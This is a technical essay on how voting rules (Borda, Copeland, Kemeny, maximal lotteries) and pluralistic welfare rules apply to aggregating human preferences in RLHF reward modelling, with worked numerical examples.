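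To see what the loss does with three or more responses, one has to add it up over all pairs. If a share P(y ≻ z) of labels favour y and the rest favour z, their average contribution is

−M(y, z) · s(r(y) − r(z)) + (c/2)(r(y) − r(z))²,

where M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y) is the majority margin. The two sides' labels partly cancel, and what remains is proportional to the margin. When the score is sharp and the penalty nearly vanishes, s is close to 1 if y has the higher reward and −1 if it has the lower. Training then looks for the order with the highest total margin, where a contest counts positively if the order agrees with the majority and negatively if it doesn't. A 76–24 contest has 2.6 times the weight of a 60–40 contest. Copeland would weight them equally.

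This is the objective of a different voting method, *Kemeny's rule*, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual pairwise judgments. The rule scores a ranking by summing P(y ≻ z) over every pair in which the ranking places y above z. Since P(y ≻ z) = (1 + M(y, z))/2, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the sum of the margins M(y, z) over those pairs.

A cycle shows the difference. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another 36% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 24% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 64–36, B beats C by 76–24 and C beats A by 60–40. Each response has one win, so all three tie under Copeland, and Copeland RLHF gives them the same reward. Kemeny's rule picks A, B, C, which scores 0.64 + 0.76 + 0.40 = 1.80, ahead of B, C, A with 1.72. In effect, it overrules the narrowest majority, the one for C over A. Soft Copeland,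 with a sharp score and a vanishing penalty, also returns A, B, C. Borda instead ranks them B, A, C, with scores of 1.12, 1.04 and 0.84.

With a large penalty, Soft Copeland instead ranks responses in the Borda order. The penalty keeps the rewards close together, where s is nearly linear, so the best reward for each response is proportional to its total margin over the others. Relaxing the penalty moves the loss from Borda towards Kemeny, and neither extreme is Copeland.

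The experiments by An and colleagues do not rule this out. They used artificial preferences over five, seven or nine responses, each with its own freely adjustable score. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities had a stable structure and became erratic near ties, while Bradley-Terry often missed the Condorcet winner when the data mixed several hidden contexts. But Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so success in those cases doesn't show which rule soft Copeland follows. It may well be a useful loss, but it is named after the wrong rule.

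### Kemeny's rule as a target

An and colleagues also propose a *Soft Kemeny* loss, σ(−Δ/τ), which targets Kemeny's rule directly. As τ shrinks, the loss for a label approaches 0 if the rewards order the pair as the label does and 1 if they don't, so the total loss approaches the number of disagreements. They prove that in this limit the rewards that minimize the loss give a Kemeny ranking, provided that the reward model can express one. When κ is small, Soft Copeland without its penalty is a rescaled Soft Kemeny.

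Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, had already published the same loss as a way to rank AI systems and game players. On a five-voter version of the running example, their loss put B first, while Elo, the chess rating system based on a rescaled Bradley-Terry model, put A first. They also prove that the loss always falls as a Condorcet winner's score rises, so when there is such a winner the loss has no minimum, as with Copeland RLHF. They cap the scores, and the winner's score is at the cap in the best solution.

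Finding the exact Kemeny ranking takes a lot of computation, because even ten responses can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. The loss avoids searching through these rankings, but training can settle on a solution that isn't the best. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. When a Condorcet winner existed, training put it first in at least 92% of cases in every size group up to 500 options, but in only 56% of cases above that. On the smaller sets, where they could compute the exact Kemeny ranking, the result differed from it on fewer than 5% of pairs on average.

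The best philosophical defence of majority rule with several options is a defence of Kemeny's rule. With two options, the majority's choice lets as many people as possible get their way. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (Risse 2005) extends this reasoning to Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that upholds the most votes across all pairwise contests. Majority rule can therefore still be applied when the majorities form a cycle. No ranking can respect all of them, so the rule chooses one that overrides as few individual votes as possible.

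There is also a statistical argument for Kemeny's rule. If a correct ranking exists, and each person judges each pair independently with the same better-than-even chance of being right, then Kemeny's ranking is the one that makes the votes most probable. It is also the most probable central ranking under the Mallows model. But Risse notes that a similar argument supports Borda. If the aim is to find the single best option, and people are only slightly better than chance, Borda's winner is the most probable answer.

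Risse concludes that neither side has an argument that should convince the other. Borda adds up the support for each option, Kemeny's rule adds up the support for each ranking, and someone who cares about one total has no particular reason to switch to the other. This seems right about the general principles, but it is less satisfying for a developer, who has to choose a loss function and will probably care more about how each rule behaves with noisy labels.

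### The lost margins

The usual objection to Copeland is that it ignores margins. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) calls this a key drawback, since an option that wins narrowly still gets a full point. In a contest split 50.1% to 49.9%, a few people can change both options' scores by changing their minds, while a shift from 70% to 95% changes neither score. Copeland scores are also coarse, so ties are common.

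The paper's remedy counts a near-tie as half a win for each side, but the rule then no longer guarantees that a Condorcet winner is elected, which was its main attraction. In the running example, if any result between 40% and 60% counts as a draw, A scores 1.5, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5, so A wins even though B is the Condorcet winner. If only results between 45% and 55% count as draws, B wins again with 2 points, so the outcome depends on the threshold the developer chooses.

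A less drastic remedy is to use margins only to break ties between equal Copeland scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such variant, *leximax Copeland*, which Ge and colleagues designed for reward models with limited features. Kemeny's rule uses margins throughout, yet it never rejects a Condorcet winner. The objection therefore counts against Copeland much more than against majority rule itself.

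Copeland's defenders can also reply that margins measure how many people prefer a response, not how much they care. Discarding margins doesn't make the potential welfare loss unlimited, either. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that, under a Plackett-Luce model of choice, Copeland's distortion has an upper limit that depends on choice sharpness and not on the number of responses. Borda's distortion has such a limit too, so this result answers the objection but doesn't favor Copeland over Borda.

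Counting wins can also work well in practice. Lanctot and colleagues used several methods to rank 52,958 players of the board game Diplomacy and then predict the results of 3,000 further games. Each game ranks seven players, giving 21 pairs. On average, Copeland and Elo each got 8.34 pairs wrong per game, and the new loss got 8.10 wrong. Copeland was the best of the established voting rules that they could run on so many players. However, the test was easy for a rule that ignores margins, because almost no pairs of players had met before and so few pairs had a margin.

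None of this helps the 40% of people in the running example who rank B last, because Copeland and Kemeny's rule both give them B every time. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a separate failing and propose a further requirement, *group preference matching*, under which each group's favourite responses would appear in proportion to the group's size.

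## The case for a lottery over responses

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny's rule are all designed to put one response first, and a language model trained strongly to favour that response will give it to everyone. In a Condorcet cycle, whichever response comes first, a majority would prefer a different one. Some researchers therefore want the model to choose at random among several responses, with calculated probabilities.

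### Why a cycle has no natural winner

In the previous section's cycle, 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 36% rank them B, C, A, and 24% rank them C, A, B. A reward model that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Copeland ties all three responses. Borda picks B, although 64% of people prefer A to B, and Kemeny's rule picks A, although 60% prefer C to A.

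*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, if no contest is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and the scores can follow it. The standard fit may still fail to find such scores, as it does in the running example. When there are no ties, any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves, so a developer can look for cycles by checking triples.

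A reward model has to break a tie between responses, and Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that noise in the data determines which response gets the slight edge that later training magnifies. They compare reward modelling to finding a Copeland winner, but they define that winner as the response with the highest total preference over the alternatives, which is Borda's criterion when preferences are measured as win rates. The difference doesn't matter in a perfectly balanced cycle, because all the responses tie under both rules.

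### How likely cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also calculates how often cycles should arise. It considers n responses and a panel of m labellers, each with a complete ranking, and looks for cycles in the panel's majorities. Under the *impartial culture* assumption, each labeller independently draws a ranking at random, with all n! rankings equally likely. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is then at least

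1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither n nor m. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

A rough calculation shows that cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three labellers can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, a larger set of responses can be split into separate triples, each with an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle. With 30 responses, the chance that at least one of the ten triples forms a cycle is 44%, and with 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true figures are higher because this count ignores overlapping triples.

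The second result assumes instead that every labeller draws a ranking from the same Plackett-Luce model. If the responses' weights, e^(r(y)), stay within fixed bounds, the formula has the same form, but its constants depend on the bounds and on the number of labellers. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labellers and to 1/n with any even number.

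However, these results describe the panel, not the population it is drawn from. When everyone draws their rankings from the same Plackett-Luce model, the population's win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the population has no cycles. Suppose one response has nine times the weight of each rival, so that the population prefers it to each of them by 90–10. In a panel of three, any particular rival still has a 2.8% chance of winning at least two votes, so with enough rivals, one of them will almost certainly defeat the favourite. Adding more labellers would correct this mistake. Under impartial culture, adding labellers would not help, but only because every contest in the population is an exact tie.

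The theorems therefore give a developer good reason to expect cycles when a few people judge many responses, but much less reason to think that a large population's preferences are cyclic. A more relevant simulation for large populations, in the same paper, divides a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. Neither the theorems nor the simulation shows how often cycles appear in real preference data, which is an empirical question.

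### The maximal lottery

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a way to handle cycles in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses y and the second chooses z, the first receives the majority margin M(y, z) and the second loses the same amount. Both players may choose at random. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game, meaning a distribution p for which

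Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0, summed over all responses y,

holds for every response z. If no single response has an advantage over p, no mixture of responses has one either. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists, and with a short list of responses a computer can find it quickly by linear programming.

In the cycle above, the margins are 0.28 for A over B, 0.52 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. The lottery has to break even against each response:

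- against A: −0.28 p(B) + 0.20 p(C) = 0
- against B: 0.28 p(A) − 0.52 p(C) = 0
- against C: −0.20 p(A) + 0.52 p(B) = 0

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the only solution is 52% A, 20% B and 28% C. In any cycle of three, a response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Response | Share ranking it first | Borda score | Probability in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
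| A | 40% | 1.04 | **52%** |
| B | 36% | **1.12** | 20% |
| C | 24% | 0.84 | 28% |

The lottery gives Borda's winner the lowest probability. It also gives C a higher probability than B, although fewer people rank C first. The probabilities are set so that no alternative beats the lottery by a majority on average, and they need not match the sizes of the groups.

In the running example from the first section, B beats both A and C by a margin of 0.2, so there is no cycle. Against an opponent who always chooses B, a lottery's expected margin is −0.2(1 − p(B)), which is negative unless p(B) = 1. The maximal lottery therefore always gives B, and the same argument applies to any Condorcet winner.

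When there is no Condorcet winner and no contest is tied, the lottery mixes at least three responses. All of them belong to the *Smith set*, the smallest set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. A member of the Smith set can still be left out of the mixture. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives a cycle of four responses in which one beats another by two to one but gets a probability of zero.

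### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can produce far too many responses for linear programming. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a version of the game that a developer can play by training. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability P(y ≻ z) that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can therefore represent a cycle. The language model π is then trained to maximise its win rate against the strongest possible opponent π′:

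max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′).

A win rate is (1 + M)/2, so this is the same game with the payoffs rescaled. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that its solution is the maximal lottery. This holds even if some people are indifferent between two responses, as long as they pick each with equal probability. Labellers who tend to pick the first response they see would break this condition, so the developer needs to randomise the order.

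Training two language models against each other takes a lot of memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one model can play both sides. If both players start as the same model, they face the same payoffs and make the same updates, so they stay identical. In practice, the model generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others.

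This reward is a Borda score measured against the responses that the model currently produces, which changes the result. Suppose the model in the running example starts by giving A, B and C equally often. A has the highest win rate at first because it beats C unanimously. As training makes C rarer, that victory counts for less, and once C falls below 20% of the output, B has a higher win rate than A. B then comes to dominate the output. If the preferences form a cycle, the model can keep circling, because C does best when A is common, B does best when C is common, and A does best when B is common. The guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove applies to the average of all the model's versions during training, not to the last one.

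Munos and colleagues avoid having to store old versions. In their *Nash-MD* algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, and the latest version itself converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. That game includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as ordinary RLHF does. Halpern and colleagues write the payoff as

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π₀),

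where π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far a model has moved from it, and τ is the weight of the penalty. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty guarantees a single equilibrium. There, a response's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The penalty can matter more than the lottery. If the starting model in the running example produces all three replies equally often, training with τ = 0.1 gives 64% B, 31% A and 5% C. With τ = 0.01, B gets more than 99.9%. A's 31% depends heavily on the starting model, so it isn't simply a concession to the 40% who prefer A. If that model had rarely produced A, A would be rarer after training too.

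### Arguments for mixing

Munos and colleagues argue that a lottery over responses reflects diverse preferences better than a single response does. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of the groups makes RLHF switch entirely from one response to another, whereas the lottery still gives each response a probability close to one third.

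The lottery's probabilities can also jump when a shift in preferences replaces a cycle with a Condorcet winner. Suppose 49% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 21% rank them C, A, B. The lottery chooses A with probability 58%, B with probability 2% and C with probability 40%. If 2% of the population moves from the third group to the first, A narrowly beats C and becomes the Condorcet winner, and C's probability drops from 40% to zero.

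A better argument is that if the same lottery is maximal for two groups separately, it is also maximal for both together, because the combined margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. Maskin used a similar requirement in his defence of Borda. Swamy and colleagues note that no rule that picks a single winner can have both this kind of consistency and the lottery's other properties, which include always choosing a Condorcet winner. The lottery also has the lowest possible worst-case distortion under one standard model of noisy choice, and exact copies of a response do not affect it.

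Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name its favourite of three colours and generated 2,048 artificial comparisons for each experiment. With the preferences of the running example, RLHF almost always produced Borda's choice, while self-play almost always produced the majority's. When they removed the least popular colour, RLHF switched to the majority's choice and self-play did not change. When the preferences formed a balanced cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one of them.

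The experiments confirm that the training method finds the lottery when there is one prompt with three one-word answers. They don't show that people would prefer the results in open-ended conversation. The stability in the second experiment doesn't always hold either. For example, removing C from the 40–36–24 cycle would raise A's probability from 52% to 100%.

### The costs of randomness

Random answers suit some questions much better than others. If people disagree about which of three poems is best, choosing among them at random does little harm. If a cycle results from labellers' mistakes about a factual question, one response is right, but the lottery will still give wrong answers in a fixed share of conversations. Two people who ask for the same advice may also get contradictory answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that the right response depends on the context and leave the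 problem to future work.

Mixing responses can lower average satisfaction, even on matters of taste. In the 40–36–24 cycle, the lottery gives people their first choice 35% of the time and their last choice just as often. Always choosing B would give 36% of people their first choice and only 24% their last. The lottery's advantage is that no group gets its last choice every time, as that 24% would if the response were always B. A developer who mainly cares about average satisfaction would probably prefer B here.

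The exact proportions are also hard to justify. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is some function Ψ of the win rate. They prove that the game always selects a Condorcet winner, when one exists, if and only if Ψ is lower than its value at one half for every win rate below one half, and at least that value for every win rate above it. Many functions meet this condition. Using the log odds of each win rate in the 40–36–24 cycle would change the lottery to 54% A, 19% B and 27% C. Counting only which response wins each contest would give one third each. All three versions choose Condorcet winners when they exist and stay within the Smith set, so those two requirements do not determine how often each response should appear.

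By the same theorem, a preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it gets the direction of each majority right and treats a response as tied with itself. To keep the lottery within the Smith set when Ψ is continuous at one half, the payoffs for y against z and for z against y must also add up to the same total for every pair. In practice, this means the predictions P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) must add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

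Training also remains harder than in ordinary RLHF. The preference model judges pairs of responses, so scoring a batch takes more comparisons. The convergence proof for Nash-MD assumes that the probability of every response can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of a neural network. Researchers are still working on faster and more reliable methods, such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025).

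### The majority still takes everything

Lotteries usually don't protect minorities, which is the most serious objection for anyone who turns to them for that purpose. In the running example, the 40% who rank B last get B every time, as they do under Copeland. With only two responses, a 51% majority is enough to exclude the other 49%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents the rarity of Condorcet winners as good for minorities, because without one the lottery has to mix responses. But under the paper's Plackett-Luce model, Condorcet winners are rare because there are few labellers. The population itself has one unless its top responses are exactly tied, and with enough labellers the lottery would choose that response alone.

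Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could fix this. Their target is *preference matching*. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the model should produce it 51% of the time. When win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, this means giving each response a probability proportional to e^(r(y)). They prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the win rate can make this distribution the game's only equilibrium in every case.

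The proof assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. A payoff that uses this number can work, but for a language model the number is unknown and enormous. The theorem also doesn't cover games with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a suitable penalty might still achieve matching. Ordinary RLHF can already achieve it with a small change to its objective. When win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in the running example, researchers haven't yet agreed on what distribution a model should match.

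## The case for keeping groups separate

In the running example, Borda gives everyone A, while majority contests and the maximal lottery give everyone B. Some researchers conclude that models shouldn't learn a single collective ranking when people hold different values. They want training to keep each group's preferences separate, at least until somebody has openly decided how to combine them.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case. Half of a population gets rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 from responses A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, 1/2 and 1, so the two halves rank the responses in opposite orders. Every pairwise contest is a tie, so Borda and Copeland tie all three responses and every lottery over them is maximal. A reward model trained on a finite sample will put one response slightly ahead by chance, and if that response is A or C,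 half the population gets nothing. A developer who knew both groups' rewards could pick B, which gives everyone 1/2. Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each half an average of 1/2, so the argument for B also needs a reason to prefer a certain compromise to a gamble.

### An explicit welfare rule

In *multi-party RLHF*, which Zhong and colleagues propose, the developer records the labeller's group with every comparison, fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each group, and only then combines the groups, using a formula chosen in advance. Small groups supply few labels, so the method assumes that all groups judge responses by the same few underlying features and differ only in how they weigh them. Under this assumption, one group's labels can improve the estimates for another. The method also computes a range of plausible rewards for each group and optimises the language model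 for the low end of that range, so that a response doesn't win just because few people have rated it.

The paper analyses three formulas. *Utilitarian* welfare is the groups' average utility, *Nash* welfare multiplies the groups' utilities together, and *egalitarian* welfare is the utility of the worst-off group. To apply them to the running example, suppose group 1 gets 1 from B, 0.2 from A and 0 from C, while group 2 gets 1 from A, 0.5 from C and 0 from B. If the first two formulas weight groups by size and the model can mix responses, the best policies are:

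| Welfare rule | Best policy | Group 1's average utility | Group 2's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B always | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nash | A 50%, B 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian | A 56%, B 44% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Group 2 gets the same outcome under the utilitarian rule as under majority voting. If group 1 got 0.9 from A instead of 0.2, the utilitarian and Nash rules would always choose A, and the egalitarian rule would choose it 91% of the time. So whether a minority is protected depends on which welfare formula somebody chooses, not only on keeping the groups separate.

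*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a way to postpone the choice. The developer trains a small portfolio of policies so that, for each of a wide range of welfare formulas, at least one policy comes close to the best achievable result. In the table's example, a single policy would almost be enough, because the even mix of A and B reaches 93% of the best utilitarian value and 90% of the best egalitarian value.

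Another difficulty is that comparisons fix only the differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of group 2's rewards wouldn't change any predicted choice or the utilitarian policy, but under the egalitarian rule group 2 would count as better off whatever happened, and the model would always produce B. The egalitarian and Nash rules therefore need a meaningful zero point for each group, which the comparisons can't supply. Scale is a problem for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, because a group that answers more consistently gets larger gaps between its fitted rewards. Its preferences then count for more under the utilitarian rule, and under the egalitarian rule it can look better off than it is. Nash welfare avoids this because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

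MaxMin-RLHF, another 2024 method, applies the egalitarian rule without group labels. Zhong and colleagues describe it as learning a mixture of reward models from the pooled data, then training one language model to serve the worst-off group. In the running example, it should produce the result in the last row of the table if it finds the two groups and puts their rewards on the right scale.

### Shares in proportion to group size

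Other researchers want the model's answers to vary as the population's preferences do. Xiao and colleagues propose group preference matching, which divides people into groups that are each consistent enough for a Bradley-Terry model to describe. It applies preference matching within each group, then averages the resulting distributions, weighted by group size, to get the language model's target distribution. In the running example, the target is 60% B and 40% A.

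Xiao and colleagues state that this target always exists and doesn't depend on how one divides the population. It does always exist, because in the extreme each person can be a group. But it can depend on the division if a group's win rates only have to fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Treating everyone as one group gives every pair a win rate of one half, so each response gets a third. Treating the halves as separate groups gives A and C half each and B nothing. The target is unique if each group's full rankings must follow the Plackett-Luce model, and it then equals the share of people who rank each response first. Xiao and colleagues suggest using that share as an approximation anyway.

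Social choice theorists call the resulting rule *random dictatorship*, since it amounts to picking a person at random and producing that person's favourite. A developer can't compute it from win rates, which don't determine how many people rank each response first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore work with an upper limit. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers y to each other response, so the group that favours y can't be larger than y's lowest win rate,

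u(y) = min P(y ≻ z), over all other responses z.

Their *population-proportional alignment* gives each response a probability equal to its u(y) divided by the sum of all the u's. In the running example, the lowest win rates are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the policy, which is computed from win rates alone, matches the groups' sizes exactly. It also matches them in the 40–36–24 cycle.

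The method can't always give each group its fair share. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every u is one half and each response gets a third, so each group's favourite gets only two thirds of its fair share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on win rates can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is 20% with ten responses. If every contest is a tie, the population might consist of any ranking and its reverse in equal numbers, so any response could be the favourite of half the people. At least one response must have a probability of 1/M or less, and if half the people favour that response, they get at most 2/M of their share.

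Proportionality is also incompatible with always choosing a Condorcet winner, because groups that favour anything else would get nothing. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable compromise, in which the developer chooses a number b and multiplies each u(y) by e^(b·u(y)) before normalising. As b grows, the policy approaches always choosing the Condorcet winner, if there is one. With b = 10, B's probability in the running example rises from 60% to 92%.

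Proportional output is fairer to groups than to individuals. A random user in the running example gets their favourite with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, whereas always producing B would give 60% of users their favourite. The rule also ignores second choices, so group 2 gets its last choice 60% of the time, although A was available as a compromise.

### An ensemble that reproduces the disagreement

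*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a weighted *ensemble* of reward functions instead of a single one. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses y and z, the members that rank y above z have total weight P(y ≻ z). In the running example, two members suffice, one with weight 0.6 that ranks the replies B, A, C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks them A, C, B.

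The developer then trains a language model on each member. A chatbot could show users both A and B, or merge them into one reply. It could let users choose, so that group 1 gets B and group 2 gets A. It could also use the weights to pick a model at random for each conversation, which produces the same 60–40 mixture as proportional alignment.

An approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. If one picked k people at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error on a pair with win rate p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five members are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points, however many views the population holds. Halpern and colleagues prove, however, that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known win rates.

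Their practical method adds one reward model at a time. The first model learns what share of labellers preferred each response, the next learns the error that remains, and the method readjusts the weights after each addition. The training data must therefore keep the vote shares, not just the majority's answer.

The models in a calibrated ensemble need not correspond to the real groups. Suppose again that half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Two equally weighted models that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B match every win rate. But neither model ranks A first, so the half of the population that likes A best could not choose a model that shares their preference. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for any calibrated ensemble, even if it doesn't match the real groups.

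### What comparisons can reveal about groups

Multi-party RLHF starts with labelled groups, but most preference datasets don't record who gave which answer. If y beats z exactly half the time, everyone may be indifferent and pick at random, or half the population may strongly prefer y and the other half z. With one answer per person, the two populations produce the same data, and collecting more of it won't tell them apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies how a forced choice can create this ambiguity by making indifference look like lasting disagreement.

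A second answer from the same person separates the two cases. If person i chooses y with probability p_i, and answers independently each time, they choose y twice with probability p_i². Over the whole population,

average of p_i² = (average of p_i)² + variance of p_i.

The win rate gives the average of p_i, and the share of people who choose y twice then gives the variance. A quarter of people choose y twice in the indifferent population, compared with half in the divided population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) applies the same idea to two different comparisons by the same person, and trains a model to predict both answers jointly. It also proves that, without information about who gave which answer, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much preferences vary.

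*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) compares what a developer can learn from asking each person for one comparison or two. It describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights θ, and a person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. One comparison per person identifies the population's average θ, and therefore the response with the highest average utility, but gives no information about how unequal the utilities are. For example, if half the population has weights θ and the other half has the opposite weights −θ, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever θ is. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of θ, so a developer could apply any welfare rule, including one that penalises unequal outcomes.

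These results need strong conditions. Utilities must be linear in the features, and the developer must be able to generate a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Everyone's θ must also have the same length, which rules out some people caring more than others. The equal-length condition makes average utility recoverable here, although in general it can't be recovered from pooled win rates. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) find the same limit on single comparisons in a linear model with noisy, Bradley-Terry answers, and propose collecting *ternary* preferences, over three responses at a time.

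Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough if people report whether their preference is strong, which many labelling interfaces already record. The proof assumes that everybody uses the same threshold for "strong", but labellers may well use different ones.

Asking people to choose among three responses can reveal correlations between their tastes that pairwise win rates don't show. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that utilities across the population follow a multivariate normal distribution, which allows tastes for different responses to be correlated. Suppose all responses are equally popular on average, A and A′ are nearly identical secular replies, and B is religious. Each response wins half of its pairwise comparisons, as it would if tastes for the three were unrelated. But when people pick their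 favourite of the three, about half pick B and a quarter pick each secular reply, whereas unrelated tastes would give each response a third.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses, win rates are always compatible with infinitely many normal distributions of utilities. People's choices of the best of three responses are compatible with only one, apart from shifts and rescalings that affect nobody's choices. The proof assumes that utilities are normally distributed and that no responses have utilities that are exactly tied together. A normal distribution has a single centre, so the model can represent correlated tastes but not separate camps.

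These positive results all concern the make-up of a population. A developer could use them to apply a welfare rule or match the groups' sizes, but a chatbot that gives each group its own answers would still have to identify each user's group.

### Algorithms that search for groups

The usual way to search for groups is *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between sorting people and fitting models. The developer picks a number of groups, k, and starts with k slightly different reward models. The algorithm first computes each person's probability of belonging to each group. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and the probability of choosing B over A is 0.8 under model 1 and 0.3 under model 2. Somebody who chose B then belongs to group 1 with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 73%. If they also chose B over C, and that choice has the same probabilities under the two models, the probability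 that they belong to group 1 rises to 88%.

The algorithm then sets each group's size to the average of these probabilities and retrains each model, weighting every answer by the chance that its author belongs to that group. It repeats both steps until the results barely change. MaxMin-RLHF finds its groups this way. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO applies the same loop to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such methods as inferring hidden types and training a policy for each type at the same time.

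Expectation-maximisation returns k groups whether or not the data can identify them. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half the population ranks four responses A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the four, the data are the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The data don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Asking each person both questions would settle this, but only if the dataset records that the two answers came from the same person.

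More generally, rankings of m responses cannot identify a mixture of k Plackett-Luce groups when m is 2k − 1 or less, so twelve groups need rankings of at least 24 responses. People are unlikely to rank 24 chatbot replies, so MoPLEx lengthens the rankings by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them all, in no particular order, below the ones people ranked. It then runs expectation-maximisation on the longer rankings. To save computation, it scores a few responses exactly and estimates the other scores from the gradient of the reward.

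Li and colleagues prove that adding at least k responses makes the groups identifiable, if the added responses all have different scores within each group. But the proof covers data in which any response, old or new, can rank first, whereas the training data always places the new ones below the existing ones. Nobody has judged the new responses, so they can't add information about people's tastes, only the assumption that everyone would like them less. That assumption is roughly right in one dataset, where trained ranking models scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones.

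Li and colleagues report that MoPLEx sorts rankings into groups far more accurately than methods based on pairwise comparisons. But on the dataset where it did best, the groups were four scoring criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, not people.

### Boundaries, single answers and narrower views

Someone has to decide which groups count. Zhong and colleagues take as given the list of groups, their weights and which of their preferences are admissible, and an algorithm that searches for groups still needs a value for k. The choice of groups matters most under the egalitarian rule, which ignores group size. With the utilities in the table, suppose the developer recognises a third group, 1% of the population, that gets 1 from C and nothing from A or B. The egalitarian policy then produces C 42% of the time, although group 1, still about 60% of people, gets nothing from C. A proportional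 rule would produce C about 1% of the time.

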